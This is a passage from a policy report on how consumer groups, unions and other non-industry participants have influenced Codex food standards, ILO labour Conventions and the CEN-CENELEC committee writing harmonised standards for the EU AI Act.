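Many governments changed their positions between 1991 and 1995, but nothing suggests that consumer groups did. Eight of the nine countries that abstained in 1991, including Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, voted against postponement in 1995. So did six countries that had voted against the limits in 1991, among them China and Indonesia. Opposing a delay isn't quite the same as supporting the limits, and the final vote was secret, so we can't tell how each country voted. Even so, the consumer observer made much the same argument both times,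 and was on the winning side in 1991 and the losing side in 1995.

A few governments moved towards the consumer groups' position. Finland, Norway and Sweden had voted for the limits in 1991, although they did not allow hormones as growth promoters at home. In 1995 all three voted for postponement. Finland and Sweden had joined the EU that January, which probably explains their change better than the observers' arguments do.

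Consumers International complained that the 1995 session had improved neither the transparency of Codex nor consumers' confidence in it. Because the ballot was secret, consumer groups could not tell their members how their own government had voted.

### The dairy hormone that stalled

Recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST) is a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk. Smythe (2013), in *What's the Beef with Food standards?*, traces the dispute to 1990, when the United States asked Codex to have the hormone evaluated. JECFA, the expert committee that assesses veterinary drugs, concluded that the milk needed no numerical limit on residues if farmers used rBST properly. By adopting the draft standard, Codex would therefore have told governments that the residues were not a safety problem.

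The EU moved to postpone the decision on rBST at the 1995 session that adopted the beef hormone limits, and this time it won by 33 votes to 31. Some governments voted differently on the two motions, with the United Kingdom supporting postponement only for the beef hormones, and Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea only for rBST.

By the next session, in 1997, Consumers International had sent written comments. Its observer and several delegations argued that rBST could weaken cows' immune defences and cause more udder infections, which might lead farmers to use more antibiotics. They also said that consumers opposed the hormone and got no benefit from it. The Netherlands, again speaking for the EU, proposed suspending the decision until JECFA had reviewed the evidence again and another committee had considered which "other legitimate factors" besides science should count. Members agreed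 by 38 votes to 21, with 13 abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission.

Consumers International's *The Role of Science and “Other Factors” in Codex Decisions* asked for almost the same two things as the EU's motion. It called for no decision on rBST until everyone had been able to review JECFA's full report and the committee had set a policy on other factors. The paper is undated and may have come after the motion, so although the similarity shows that the two organizations agreed, it doesn't show which had the idea first.

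The roll calls offer somewhat better evidence. Seven countries that had opposed a delay in 1995 supported the suspension in 1997: Egypt, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Sudan, Uganda and the United Kingdom. Only South Korea moved from supporting a delay to opposing the suspension. Consumers International may have influenced some of the seven. However, the 1997 motion promised a new scientific review, which is easier to support than a delay alone, and Britain had elected a new government only weeks before the vote.

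JECFA confirmed its earlier conclusion in 1998, but neither of the two committees that discussed rBST reached a consensus. Delegates expected a long argument at the 1999 session, but the United States itself proposed leaving the standard at Step 8, the last step before adoption, until agreement looked possible. The EU supported this and nobody else spoke. The proposal "took the meeting by surprise", according to a Consumers International statement in IATP's *Consumer representatives applaud a decision today*.

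Consumers International called the result a victory for consumers' health and safety. COMISA said it was disappointed, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report. COMISA's reaction is the more useful evidence, but it shows only that the industry lost, not why. The United States had lost the previous vote by 17 and may have seen no point in another.

The rBST standard was still at Step 8 in 2012, when the Commission asked JECFA for another review. Opponents raised animal welfare and antibiotic resistance, which the United States considered outside Codex's mandate, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). In 2015 the Commission had the new assessment but again declined to adopt the standard, after what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) described as a "mammoth debate".

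For at least twenty years, Codex had no standard suggesting that countries should accept milk from treated cows, which was what consumer groups wanted most. They did not get a text that described the hormone as harmful or allowed governments to ban it, but governments could still make their own decisions.

### Ractopamine and the two-vote margin

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Farmers have to use it until shortly before slaughter, so a little stays in the meat, as Smythe (2024) explains in *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle over international food*. In 2004 JECFA set an acceptable daily intake for the drug and recommended residue limits. It confirmed the intake in 2006 and the limits in 2010, when it used new data from China to estimate that consumers would get about half the acceptable intake.

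China worried about pigs' lungs, which many Chinese people eat and which hold more of the drug than muscle. JECFA's secretary replied that people eat lung instead of other meat, not in addition to it. The EU relied on its own food safety authority, which had criticised JECFA's data and methods in 2009. Consumers International also opposed the limits and thought Codex should not adopt a standard while scientists disagreed.

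After members failed to agree in 2010, the Commission's chair set up a small negotiating group. It had 11 members and two observers, Consumers International and the International Federation for Animal Health (IFAH), which represents drug manufacturers. This gave the observers unusually good access, since most governments were not in the group. But the group never reached a consensus, and the EU complained that the process had not always been transparent or neutral, according to an extract from the Commission's 2011 report published by the University of Reading.

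The United States asked for a vote in July 2011. Codex's rules allow a vote only after every effort to reach consensus, so members first had to decide whether to hold one. They decided against it by 68 votes to 59, as Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) report in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*.

In 2012 Ghana asked again. This time members voted 68 to 64 to hold a vote, and then 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

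Consumers International may not have had a chance to speak. Watershed Sentinel's *Codex Votes for Profit and Allows Ractopamine in Meat*, which sides with the opponents, reports that the chairman ended the debate while 36 countries and two observers, Consumers International and the National Health Federation, were still waiting. Although the result was narrow, one more speech probably wouldn't have changed it. USDA reported that the debate produced no substantive change in anyone's position, and Consumers International had already spent months inside the negotiating group.

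After the vote, Michael Hansen of Consumers International said that "trade concerns are trumping science" (Food Safety News, *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*), while the US beef industry thought the vote showed that Codex trusted science over politics. The adopted limit for muscle, 10 micrograms per kilogram, is stricter than the US limits of 30 for beef and 50 for pork. Consumer groups can't take credit for the stricter limit, because the number came from JECFA and the groups had opposed setting any limit.

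The dispute over zilpaterol, a similar drug made by Merck, went much the same way. In 2012 the EU and others argued against asking JECFA to assess it, since they would block a consensus whatever JECFA found. The Commission went ahead anyway. Baby Milk Action's *Codex Commission (CAC44)* reported that the Commission failed to agree on limits at its 44th session in 2021. The Commission adopted them in a vote in 2023.

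Opponents of these drugs could delay a standard for years because most members preferred consensus, but they could no longer block it once a majority was willing to vote.

### Labels on genetically modified food

Codex began work on labels for genetically modified (GM) food in 1991. Consumer and environmental groups wanted mandatory labels, with support from the EU and several allied countries. The United States and other countries that grew GM crops fiercely opposed mandatory labels. Supporters argued that people had a right to know how their food was made, while opponents argued that a label would imply a danger that scientists had not found.

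The 2011 text settled very little. In Smythe's assessment, the guidelines "essentially avoid creating a standard". The text collects existing Codex guidance on the subject, notes that countries take different approaches, and states that GM foods are not necessarily different from other foods just because of how they are made.

Under the text, any national approach to labeling GM food should be consistent with other Codex provisions. The text also can't stop one government from bringing a case against another at the World Trade Organization. Consumers International therefore overstates its effect by describing it as letting countries label GM food without the threat of a legal challenge there.

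Countries that wanted labels blocked a standard that discouraged them, and the United States blocked one that called for them. This outcome was better for consumer groups than a ban on mandatory labels, but much less than they had asked for. They may have helped to keep the subject under discussion for twenty years, though the EU might have done that without their help because it had its own labelling laws to defend.

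### Who attends the infant formula talks

Follow-up formula is a milk product for older babies and young children. Codex adopted a standard for it in 1987 and started a review after a 2010 proposal from New Zealand. Health groups worry that such products displace breastfeeding, while manufacturers want rules that let them sell the same product in many countries.

In *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (2022), Silva, Castro and colleagues used official lists to classify participants in the nutrition committee's 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019 by employer or organisation. On average, 42 per cent represented private interests and 58 per cent represented governments, universities and other public interests. Public-interest participants were the majority every year.

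Of the 67 organisations that attended as observers, 40 were business associations and 13 were scientific bodies. Four worked on human rights and breastfeeding, and fewer than one in twenty was a consumer organisation. The study found that 11 observers, all from industries connected with baby food, sent official statements on every consultation document. Breastfeeding groups may have commented on many of the documents, but apparently none commented on all of them.

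Industry also had people inside government delegations. Thirty-seven members attended at least nine sessions, and 30 of them brought somebody from the private sector. On average, private-sector participants made up 73 per cent of the French delegation and 68 per cent of the German one. Nestlé employees sat with the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations, and Danone employees with the French, Dutch, Thai and Chinese. Unlike observers, these people could help form a country's position before the meeting and advise the delegates who spoke for it.

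Industry already made up 47 per cent of the same committee between 1989 and 1991, according to an earlier count that Silva and colleagues cite. Attendance is only a rough guide to influence, because a company scientist may spend a week answering questions about vitamin levels while a single health official decides what the delegation will accept. Silva and colleagues did no interviews and could not always find out who funded the scientific and humanitarian groups, so they may have undercounted people with industry ties.

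The International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns to protect breastfeeding, has attended Codex since 1995. It wants standards to match the policies of the World Health Organization (WHO), and asks Codex to automatically include resolutions of the WHO's governing assembly in its texts. Baby Milk Action's *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence* (2017) puts industry's share of nutrition meetings at 40 per cent, close to the figure in the later study. Baby Milk Action also complains that companies pay for dinners and receptions for delegates.

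In 2017 IBFAN spoke on Codex's first panel about NGOs. IBFAN said that nearly all the other groups there represented corporate interests or were funded by them, and it called on Codex to list business associations separately from public-interest groups. Codex has not done so and still counts both as NGOs.

IBFAN's effect on the formula standard is harder to judge. Silva and colleagues counted participants and did not analyze the standard's text, and the period they studied ended four years before Codex adopted the revised standard in 2023. Finding out what IBFAN won or lost would require tracing its comments through the drafts.

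### Labels on the front of the packet

In 2017, Codex started work on simplified nutrition labels for the front of food packets. More than 30 governments had already introduced such labels, from traffic-light colours to the black "stop sign" warnings that Chile puts on food high in sugar, salt or fat. Makers of such food had a reason to prefer milder labels.

The first working group included 44 member countries and 20 observers, of which 14 represented the food industry and four represented consumers or public health. When the food-labelling committee discussed a draft in May 2019, 19 industry observers and seven public-interest observers took part. Nine people from Coca-Cola attended, five of them on the delegations of Australia, Mexico, India, Argentina and Chile.

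Delegates disagreed about details that could matter a lot. They debated whether to recommend a single type of label in each country or region, whether governments should have to involve industry when designing a label, and whether warnings about individual nutrients counted as front-of-packet labels. If Codex's definition left these warnings out, a country that used them could not cite the guidelines for support.

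Public-health critics noticed that the 2019 draft did not mention diet-related diseases such as diabetes, the main reason for the labels. They feared that having so many industry representatives present would lead to guidance that put trade first, and they wanted governments to stay free to require strong labels. The fear was reasonable, but nobody had shown that an industry observer caused the omission. Codex adopted guidelines in 2021, but the attendance figures don't show who shaped them.

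### Did observers win only alongside the EU?

In the four disputes with a reasonably clear outcome, public-interest observers and the EU were on the same side every time.

| Dispute | What consumer groups wanted | Main allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones | No limits | EU | Limits rejected in 1991, adopted in 1995 |
| rBST | No standard | EU | Still no standard in 2015 |
| Ractopamine | No limits | EU and China | Limits adopted in 2012 |
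| GM labels | Support for mandatory labels | EU and other countries | Countries left to decide in 2011 |

This fits the sceptics' prediction that observers succeed only when powerful governments already agree with them. It also shows that such support isn't enough, because the EU and China lost on ractopamine even though they together produced about 70 per cent of the world's pork.

Recounting the open votes without the EU's members gives an idea of how much the alliance mattered. For 1991, the recount excludes the ten EEC members that voted.

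| Vote | Actual result | Without EEC or EU members |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt beef hormone limits, 1991 | Rejected, 12–27 | Rejected, 12–17 |
| Postpone beef hormone limits, 1995 | Rejected, 28–31 | Rejected, 14–31 |
| Postpone rBST, 1995 | Passed, 33–31 | Rejected, 19–30 |
| Suspend rBST, 1997 | Passed, 38–21 | Passed, 23–21 |

The EU's votes changed the outcome only once, when members first postponed the rBST standard. Without that postponement, the Commission would probably have voted on the standard in 1995 and might well have adopted it. In 1991 and 1997, the consumer groups' side would have won even if every EEC or EU member had been absent.

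But the recount understates the EU's importance. The EU led the opposition in every case, and 11 of the 23 other countries that voted to suspend rBST in 1997 were European neighbours, including Cyprus and Turkey. Smythe notes that countries that depend on selling to the EU often vote with it, as do Norway and Switzerland.

Consumer groups may also have influenced the EU long before it reached Codex. Finland, Norway and Sweden told the Commission in 1991 that consumers' concerns were one reason they did not allow growth hormones. If campaigners had persuaded their own governments, they could have greatly influenced the votes at Codex and still seemed to add nothing there. But they could have had that influence through national politics without an observer's seat.

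The governments had other motives too. European and Chinese pig farmers were not allowed to use ractopamine, so they would have faced competition from farmers who could. Smythe argues that governments' positions on these drugs reflect the interests and power of meat producers, processors and drug companies. Consumer groups may have had their strongest allies where their cause suited somebody's trade interests.

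To separate the observers' influence from the EU's, we need cases where observers wanted something for themselves. Consumer groups asked for better access throughout the 1990s and received a lot of encouragement, but observers still can't attend the Codex Commission's Executive Committee, and JECFA still has no seats for interest groups. In 1995 the Commission agreed to advise FAO and WHO that letting consumers and other organisations observe JECFA's meetings would make decisions more transparent. In 1999 it considered letting a few NGOs observe the Executive Committee. Several countries objected that this would be unfair to members who could not attend, and the Commission passed the question to another committee.

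### Stopping a text and writing one

Stopping a standard at Codex is much easier than writing one. As long as members want consensus, an observer needs only a few determined governments to keep objecting to block a standard. To add its own clause, it needs a government to propose the wording, a committee to accept it and nobody important to object. We would therefore expect consumer groups to have more success at blocking standards than at adding to them, even if they worked equally hard at both.

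Famous disputes may also be unrepresentative of observers' work. Codex adopts dozens of texts a year without a vote, and observers may improve many of them without publicity.

In a small dispute in 1997, some delegations and observers wanted to allow "low fat" claims on naturally fatty foods, especially milk products, if producers had significantly reduced the fat. A cheese could then have carried the claim while still containing a lot of fat. Consumers International and several delegations, which the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report does not name, strongly opposed any exception. The Commission adopted the guidelines without one, though it noted that committees for particular foods could still propose different rules if they justified them. Consumers International was again opposing an addition to the text, and it again had support from governments.

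There are clearer examples of specialist trade and technical bodies changing the content of a Codex text. In 1999 the Commission removed provisions for four additives in wine because it had agreed to work with the International Office of Vine and Wine on harmonising the rules. In 1995 it noted that the committee finishing a standard for olive oil would have to take account of any amendments from the International Olive Oil Council. Both were intergovernmental organisations, so they had the backing of states as well as expertise, and no consumer group had comparable standing on any food.

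### Technical help or commercial influence?

Supporters of the observer system think these examples show it working properly. A government official may cover hundreds of foods, while a wine chemist or a baby-food scientist knows one very well. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's 1999 report states that consumer groups, industry and professional bodies had all made valuable contributions. The Commission was discussing a paper that Codex's secretariat had prepared with Consumers International, so this was not only industry's view.

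Drug manufacturers mainly feared that politics would displace technical judgement. When Codex voted on ractopamine, IFAH welcomed the "much needed assurance" that the Commission would follow its own rules, in *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012). In the manufacturers' view, consumer groups were asking Codex to ignore three safety assessments because people disliked the idea of the drug. This argument has some force, because several objections to rBST and ractopamine were about animal welfare or public opinion, which JECFA's assessments of residues in food could not address.

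Several governments also told the 1999 session that consumer groups tended to reflect the views and culture of rich countries. Consumers International replied that it had members around the world and regional offices in developing countries.

Critics answer that companies don't supply expertise neutrally. They decide which studies to pay for and which results to bring to a meeting, and they may not want others to examine their evidence closely. In 1999 the Global Crop Protection Federation, a pesticide industry body, objected to letting observers into expert meetings on pesticide residues because the data belonged to companies. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but keeping observers out would also have left consumer groups unable to check the evidence behind a residue limit.

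Industry groups can also make one opinion look like several. In 2003 the dairy and soft-drinks federations both opposed new Codex work on packaging materials, in comments published by the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Both said, in almost identical sentences, that they knew of no trade problems with packaging and that regulators "around the world" already dealt with its safety. Silva and colleagues found a similar overlap in baby food, where Nestlé belonged to all 22 member associations of the industry's main observer at Codex.

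The evidence supports the critics' claims about access better than their claims about results. Industry has more people at meetings, more of them inside government delegations, and more capacity to comment on every draft. Yet it failed to get an rBST standard adopted in two decades, and it won on ractopamine by only two votes. Commercial influence did not guarantee a standard when a large group of governments refused to agree.

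IBFAN's proposal to list business and public-interest groups separately would make it easier to see who is speaking, but it would not apply to company employees on national delegations, whose employers the participant lists already give. A rule against companies sitting on delegations would reduce industry's advantage more, although governments would lose technical advice and companies could still lobby them at home.

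## Are the standards adopted and followed once non-industry groups have shaped them?

A strict rule on asbestos or food additives protects nobody in a country whose government ignores it. Even 25 years after the ILO's Conference adopts a Convention, only about a quarter of countries have ratified it, which gives sceptics a good case against the ILO. But some governments meet a standard without ratifying it, and unions can use their rights at the ILO to press governments for decades after the vote. Codex texts need no ratification, and trade law gives governments a reason to use them, but their legal weight has also made countries less willing to compromise.

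### How many countries ratify

Using data up to 1999, Boockmann estimated that a member country had a 16.6 per cent chance of ratifying an ILO Convention within ten years of its adoption, and a 25.3 per cent chance within 25 years. He included only countries that were already members when the Conference adopted the Convention. A simple count of ratifications can mislead because countries that joined the ILO late have had less time to ratify, and many African states ratified a batch of Conventions around independence.

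| Group | Chance of ratification within 25 years |
|---|---|
| All Conventions, all countries | 25.3% |
| Human rights Conventions | 49.4% |
| Conventions on all other subjects | 23.6% |
| Industrialised democracies | 39.1% |
| All other countries | 21.4% |

Conventions on health and safety were ratified less than average, as were those on other working conditions. Employers seldom oppose safety Conventions in the final vote, but this doesn't seem to lead more countries to ratify them.

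Governments often vote for a Convention and then don't ratify it. Voting for one requires little of them, but ratifying it usually means changing the law and reporting to the ILO on how they apply it. The ILO's Constitution requires governments to put each new standard before their parliament, normally within a year, but the ILO found in 1977 that fewer than half of its members fully complied. If countries ratify Convention 193 on platform work at the average pace for Conventions, about 31 of the 187 member states will have ratified it by 2036 and 47 by 2051.

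By 2023, 37 years after its adoption, 35 ILO member states had ratified the asbestos Convention, fewer than one in five. The Convention left most decisions about bans to national governments, so weak wording doesn't guarantee wide ratification. But the ratification count understates how many countries restrict asbestos, because the EU's ban applied to all its members whether or not they had ratified.

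A weaker text can do more good than a stricter one if enough additional countries adopt it. Suppose a strict Convention would prevent ten deaths a year per million workers wherever governments applied it, and a looser one would prevent six. If 20 per cent of equally large countries ratified the strict version, it would prevent 2 deaths a year per million workers worldwide. The looser version would prevent 2.4 if 40 per cent ratified it, but only 1.8 if 30 per cent did. We can't tell from Boockmann's figures which case is more common, because he grouped Conventions by subject, not strictness.

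Ratification has also become somewhat less important for workplace safety. The ILO treats some Conventions as "fundamental", meaning that they cover core principles all members must respect, even if they haven't ratified the Conventions. By 2022 it had added two general Conventions on safety and health to this group (International Court of Justice, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 2026). The asbestos and benzene Conventions are not in the group, so their specific rules still bind only countries that ratify them.

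### What happens after ratification

By 1997, governments had reversed fewer than one in 100 of their ratifications of ILO Conventions, not counting Conventions that the ILO later revised.

Compliance is a bigger problem. The ILO's committee of legal experts reads governments' reports and publishes an "observation" when it finds that a country has seriously failed to apply a Convention. It published 3,405 observations between 1990 and 1997. By Boockmann's count, about 90 per cent went to countries that received more than one about the same Convention in that period. Many governments had evidently ratified a Convention and then failed to apply it properly for some time.

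*Reporting Compliance* (Ma, 2024) describes earlier evidence on whether ratifying ILO Conventions improves working conditions as mixed. Some studies found that wages and welfare provision often rose after ratification, but Peksen and Blanton (2017) concluded that Conventions could have side effects that left workers worse off. Any such study has to rule out other explanations, because a country that is getting richer may raise wages and ratify Conventions at the same time, and a government with a bad record may ratify to improve its image.

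Ma avoided part of this problem by comparing two kinds of supervision within the ILO. In the routine kind, governments submit regular reports on themselves and the legal experts assess them. In the other, a union or employers' organisation complains that a government has violated freedom of association, and a committee of government, employer and worker members investigates. Ma collected records on 177 countries from 1985 to 2012, including more than 3,000 complaints, and compared how labour rights changed in countries after they became subject to each kind of report.

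Routine reports led to better laws and policies but no measurable change in how governments treated unions and labour activists. Reports that began with a complaint improved both. Ma attributes this to unions knowing things that governments leave out of their own reports, such as recent arrests of organisers. The ILO can use this information to check a government's claims and give more specific advice.

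The study covers the right to organise and bargain, so it can't show that complaints would make factories safer. Unions also tend to complain when treatment is unusually bad, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway. Still, the study gives some reason to think that the rights unions have after a standard is adopted matter, as well as their votes on the text.

Those rights are considerable. Governments must send unions and employers' organisations their reports on ratified Conventions, and if either comments, the ILO asks the government for more information. Any delegate to the Conference, including a workers' delegate, can also file a formal complaint against a country that has ratified a Convention. Governments can file complaints against each other too, but rarely want to. Boockmann cites a count of 22 such complaints up to 1994, only five of them made by governments.

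Consumer groups have no similar way to enforce a Codex standard. Only governments can bring a dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and they usually do so because another country's rule is too strict for their exporters, not because it is too weak to protect that country's consumers.

### Codex texts in national law

Countries can adopt a Codex standard into national law without ratifying it. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?* searched legislation around the world for rules that reproduced two Codex texts, one on food additives and the other on vitamin and mineral supplements. The study relied on a United Nations database of food laws, reports by the US Department of Agriculture and online translation.

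Some countries defer to Codex almost completely. A Nicaraguan ministerial agreement from 2000 made additives legal if Codex had accepted them. In 2009 Pakistan had no additive legislation as such, and its commerce ministry reportedly allowed additive imports on the basis of Codex standards. The EU, by contrast, accepted some additives in the Codex text only with a note making their use "subject to national legislation", which frustrated other members. The study concludes that Codex can contribute a good deal to national rules but that its influence is "neither automatic nor uniform".

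Matching the wording of laws in this way can't show whether inspectors enforce them. It may also miss Codex's influence on countries with their own large regulators, which can follow a Codex limit without copying the text.

The pattern still matters for consumer observers, because keeping a doubtful additive out of the Codex text could change what is legal in Nicaragua without any lobbying there. But consumer groups have had most of their success in blocking standards, and a country that relies on Codex has nothing to copy when a standard stalls. They kept Codex from approving the dairy hormone rBST, which left each government free to ban it, but that freedom is more useful to the EU than to a country with few food scientists.

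Trade law also leaves governments some room to depart from Codex standards. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled, in the dispute over beef hormones, that a country could "base" its rules on a Codex standard without conforming to it (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002, *Changing the Codex*). The ruling left members unsure how far they could depart from a standard before another country challenged them.

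### How trade law changed the bargaining

Before 1995, Codex had a reputation as a "gentleman's club". Governments often let through drafts they disliked because they could decline to apply them. From January 1995, the WTO's SPS Agreement left governments much less free to ignore Codex standards. The EU voted against the beef hormone limits that July and lost, and the limits then counted against it in its trade dispute with the United States.

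Veggeland and Borgen studied attendance at the Codex committee on general principles, which writes rules for the other committees. They treated the Cairns Group separately. It is a coalition of food-exporting countries, such as Australia, Brazil and Canada, that campaigns for freer farm trade.

| | 1989 | 1992 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | 23 | 19 | 54 | 57 |
| Government delegates | 62 | 58 | 193 | 193 |
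| Delegates from the Cairns Group | 9 | 12 | 46 | 50 |

More diplomats and officials from trade, finance and foreign ministries also attended. Veggeland and Borgen counted ten among 62 delegates in 1989 and 41 among 193 in 2001, so the share rose only from 16 to 21 per cent. These figures don't support their claim that such officials were the majority of delegates in 2000 and 2001.

Their account of the arguments is more convincing. Both researchers attended the committee's April 2001 meeting as part of the Norwegian delegation. Members discussed whether Codex's principles for analysing risk should apply to governments as well as to Codex itself, whether Codex should endorse precaution when evidence was incomplete, and which "other legitimate factors" besides science should count. The United States and the Cairns Group opposed the EU on each question, much as they did in WTO talks on agriculture,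 and the members failed to agree on any of them.

The dispute over other factors affected consumer groups, whose objections to hormones often concerned animal welfare or public opinion. The EU proposed letting Codex consider animal welfare and the environment if the competent international bodies had set requirements or made recommendations on them. Several delegations, particularly from the Cairns Group, strongly opposed this because they thought it would create trade barriers. Governments were therefore arguing over which arguments consumer observers could usefully make. A World Health Organization representative reminded the meeting that risk analysis was "a health issue with trade implications" and not the reverse.

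The SPS Agreement probably caused much of this change, since the same coalitions appeared in both places and members openly worried about trade disputes. But the attendance figures come from only four meetings of one committee, and mad cow disease and genetically modified crops would have drawn more officials to Codex in the 1990s even without the agreement.

Veggeland and Borgen counted government delegates, so their counts also don't show that companies put more effort into resisting consumer groups. Industry's share of the nutrition committee was slightly higher around 1990 than in the 2010s, so companies were well represented before Codex texts mattered in trade disputes. The clearest change after 1995 was that governments had less reason to let a standard pass as a courtesy.

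### The employers' fight over the right to strike

At the ILO, employers began in 1989 to challenge the view that Convention 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, covers strikes. The Convention, which 158 countries have ratified, protects the right of workers' and employers' organisations to organise their "activities" and "programmes" but doesn't mention strikes. The ILO's legal experts suggested in 1959 that banning strikes might breach it, and by 1992 they had concluded that it covered strikes.

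They had good reason to care, because the Convention was influencing law well outside the ILO. Trade agreements and standards from the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, incorporate it, according to PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers right to strike is protected*. The European Court of Human Rights has also considered the ILO's interpretation of the Convention in cases on union rights since at least 2002. The view of a few lawyers in Geneva could therefore affect whether a company in Europe was able to stop a strike.

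The employers' most effective protest came in 2012. Each year a Conference committee of governments, employers and workers chooses some of the failures that the legal experts have identified and discusses them with the governments concerned. That year the employers refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention 87 or referred to a right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the committee discussed none, including those about breaches of other Conventions.

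The committee resumed its work the next year but has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87. Seats on the committee let unions press governments over a Convention, but they also let employers obstruct the process without a majority, because the committee depended on both groups agreeing what to discuss.

Workers then used their seats to get around the obstruction. In July 2023 the chair of the workers' group formally asked the ILO's Director-General for the question to go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The Governing Body voted to refer it that November. Because of the ILO's three-way structure, the Court let the international federations of unions and employers argue their cases alongside governments.

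On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that strikes are among a union's "activities" in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this reading fitted the Convention's purpose and two UN human rights treaties. It also gave "great weight" to the interpretation by the ILO's supervisory bodies, which employers had called illegitimate, though it said it was not obliged to follow them.

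Some participants asked the International Court of Justice to pay special attention to the records of the Convention's negotiation, because these showed what governments, employers and workers had discussed. The Court declined to give the records more weight than it would for any other treaty, and found them inconclusive anyway. Groups with seats at the ILO therefore can't rely on a shared understanding that isn't in the text. They also need to watch, possibly for decades, how others interpret the text after adoption.

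Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’*, were surprised only that the Court was not unanimous. Both are labour lawyers who support the ruling and criticise how recent Conservative and Labour governments in the UK have approached the right to strike. Paul van der Heijden, a labour law expert, said in a news report carried by PBS that the opinion would be important for workers when they go to court.

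However, the Court did not decide "the precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike (Mishra, 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*). A government could accept the opinion and still argue that nurses may not strike, or that a union must give a month's notice. In their original request, the workers had also asked whether the ILO's legal experts could define such limits, but the Governing Body removed that question before voting. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the opinion is a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion.

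Employers are unlikely to have spent 37 years contesting the meaning of Convention 87 if it made no difference to them, so the dispute is evidence that ILO texts can have practical effects. But Convention 87 is unusually important, and we can infer little from this dispute about the value of a safety Convention that few countries have ratified.

It also shows that legal force can have drawbacks. Because the Convention was binding and widely ratified, workers had a treaty worth defending in court, but employers had a reason to disrupt the supervision of every other Convention for a year. Unions might have avoided that fight by settling for a Recommendation in 1948, but then the Court would have had no treaty to interpret.

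Employers still want to settle the matter at the International Labour Conference, where they have about a quarter of the votes, rather than at the Court, where they have none. After the referral, IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* argued that only negotiations at the Conference could provide a lasting solution. The IOE promised to keep pressing for them after the Court had given its opinion.

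## What union and civil-society seats have done in European AI standards

Europe offers a more direct test for AI than food standards or labour treaties do, because unions and consumer groups already have seats on a committee that writes safety rules for AI systems. They may speak and work on drafts but not vote, which puts them closer to Codex observers than to workers at the ILO. The committee has attracted more outsiders than European product standards committees usually do. But the best-documented changes to its texts came from the European Commission, and the committee's confidentiality rules make it hard to tell what the unions and consumer groups added.

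### How a technical standard gets legal force

Apart from a few outright bans, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is strictest on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the act gives few details. The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply them. The two had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

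Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards, but those that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

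Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Under the act, for instance, the risk that remains after a company takes precautions must be "acceptable".

Suppose software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified men and 6 per cent of qualified women. As with the safe level of asbestos, measuring the gap doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. If the standard only requires the company to record and explain the gap, the company can comply without reducing it. Natalia Giorgi, who works on standards for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), asked Corporate Europe Observatory how anyone could "technically translate human rights into standards".

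### Who votes and who may only speak

Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. CEN and CENELEC then open each draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR vote on it. Under a 2022 amendment to EU law, only these national bodies can make decisions on standards the Commission requests. According to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, the Commission wanted the change because it thought some multinationals had acquired too many votes, especially at ETSI, a third European standards body.

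EU law also guarantees places for four groups, known as the Annex III organisations: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms.

| Right | National standards bodies | Annex III organisations | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend and speak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work on drafts | Yes, through their experts | Yes, in working groups | Comments only |
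| Vote on the standard | Yes | No | No |
| Deny the standard legal force | No | No | Yes |

The four use their places very differently. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, ETUC is active in several, and ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. SBS leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects. That is a stronger position than any NGO observer holds at Codex, but SBS represents businesses, some of which may sell AI, so its leadership is weak evidence of what a public-interest group could do.

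A campaign group can also get closer to a vote by joining its national standards body. SaferAI, a non-profit, attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary this way. Companies can join the national body in every country where they have an office, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had done so. Industry made up more than half of AFNOR's AI committee, and civil society made up 4 per cent. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

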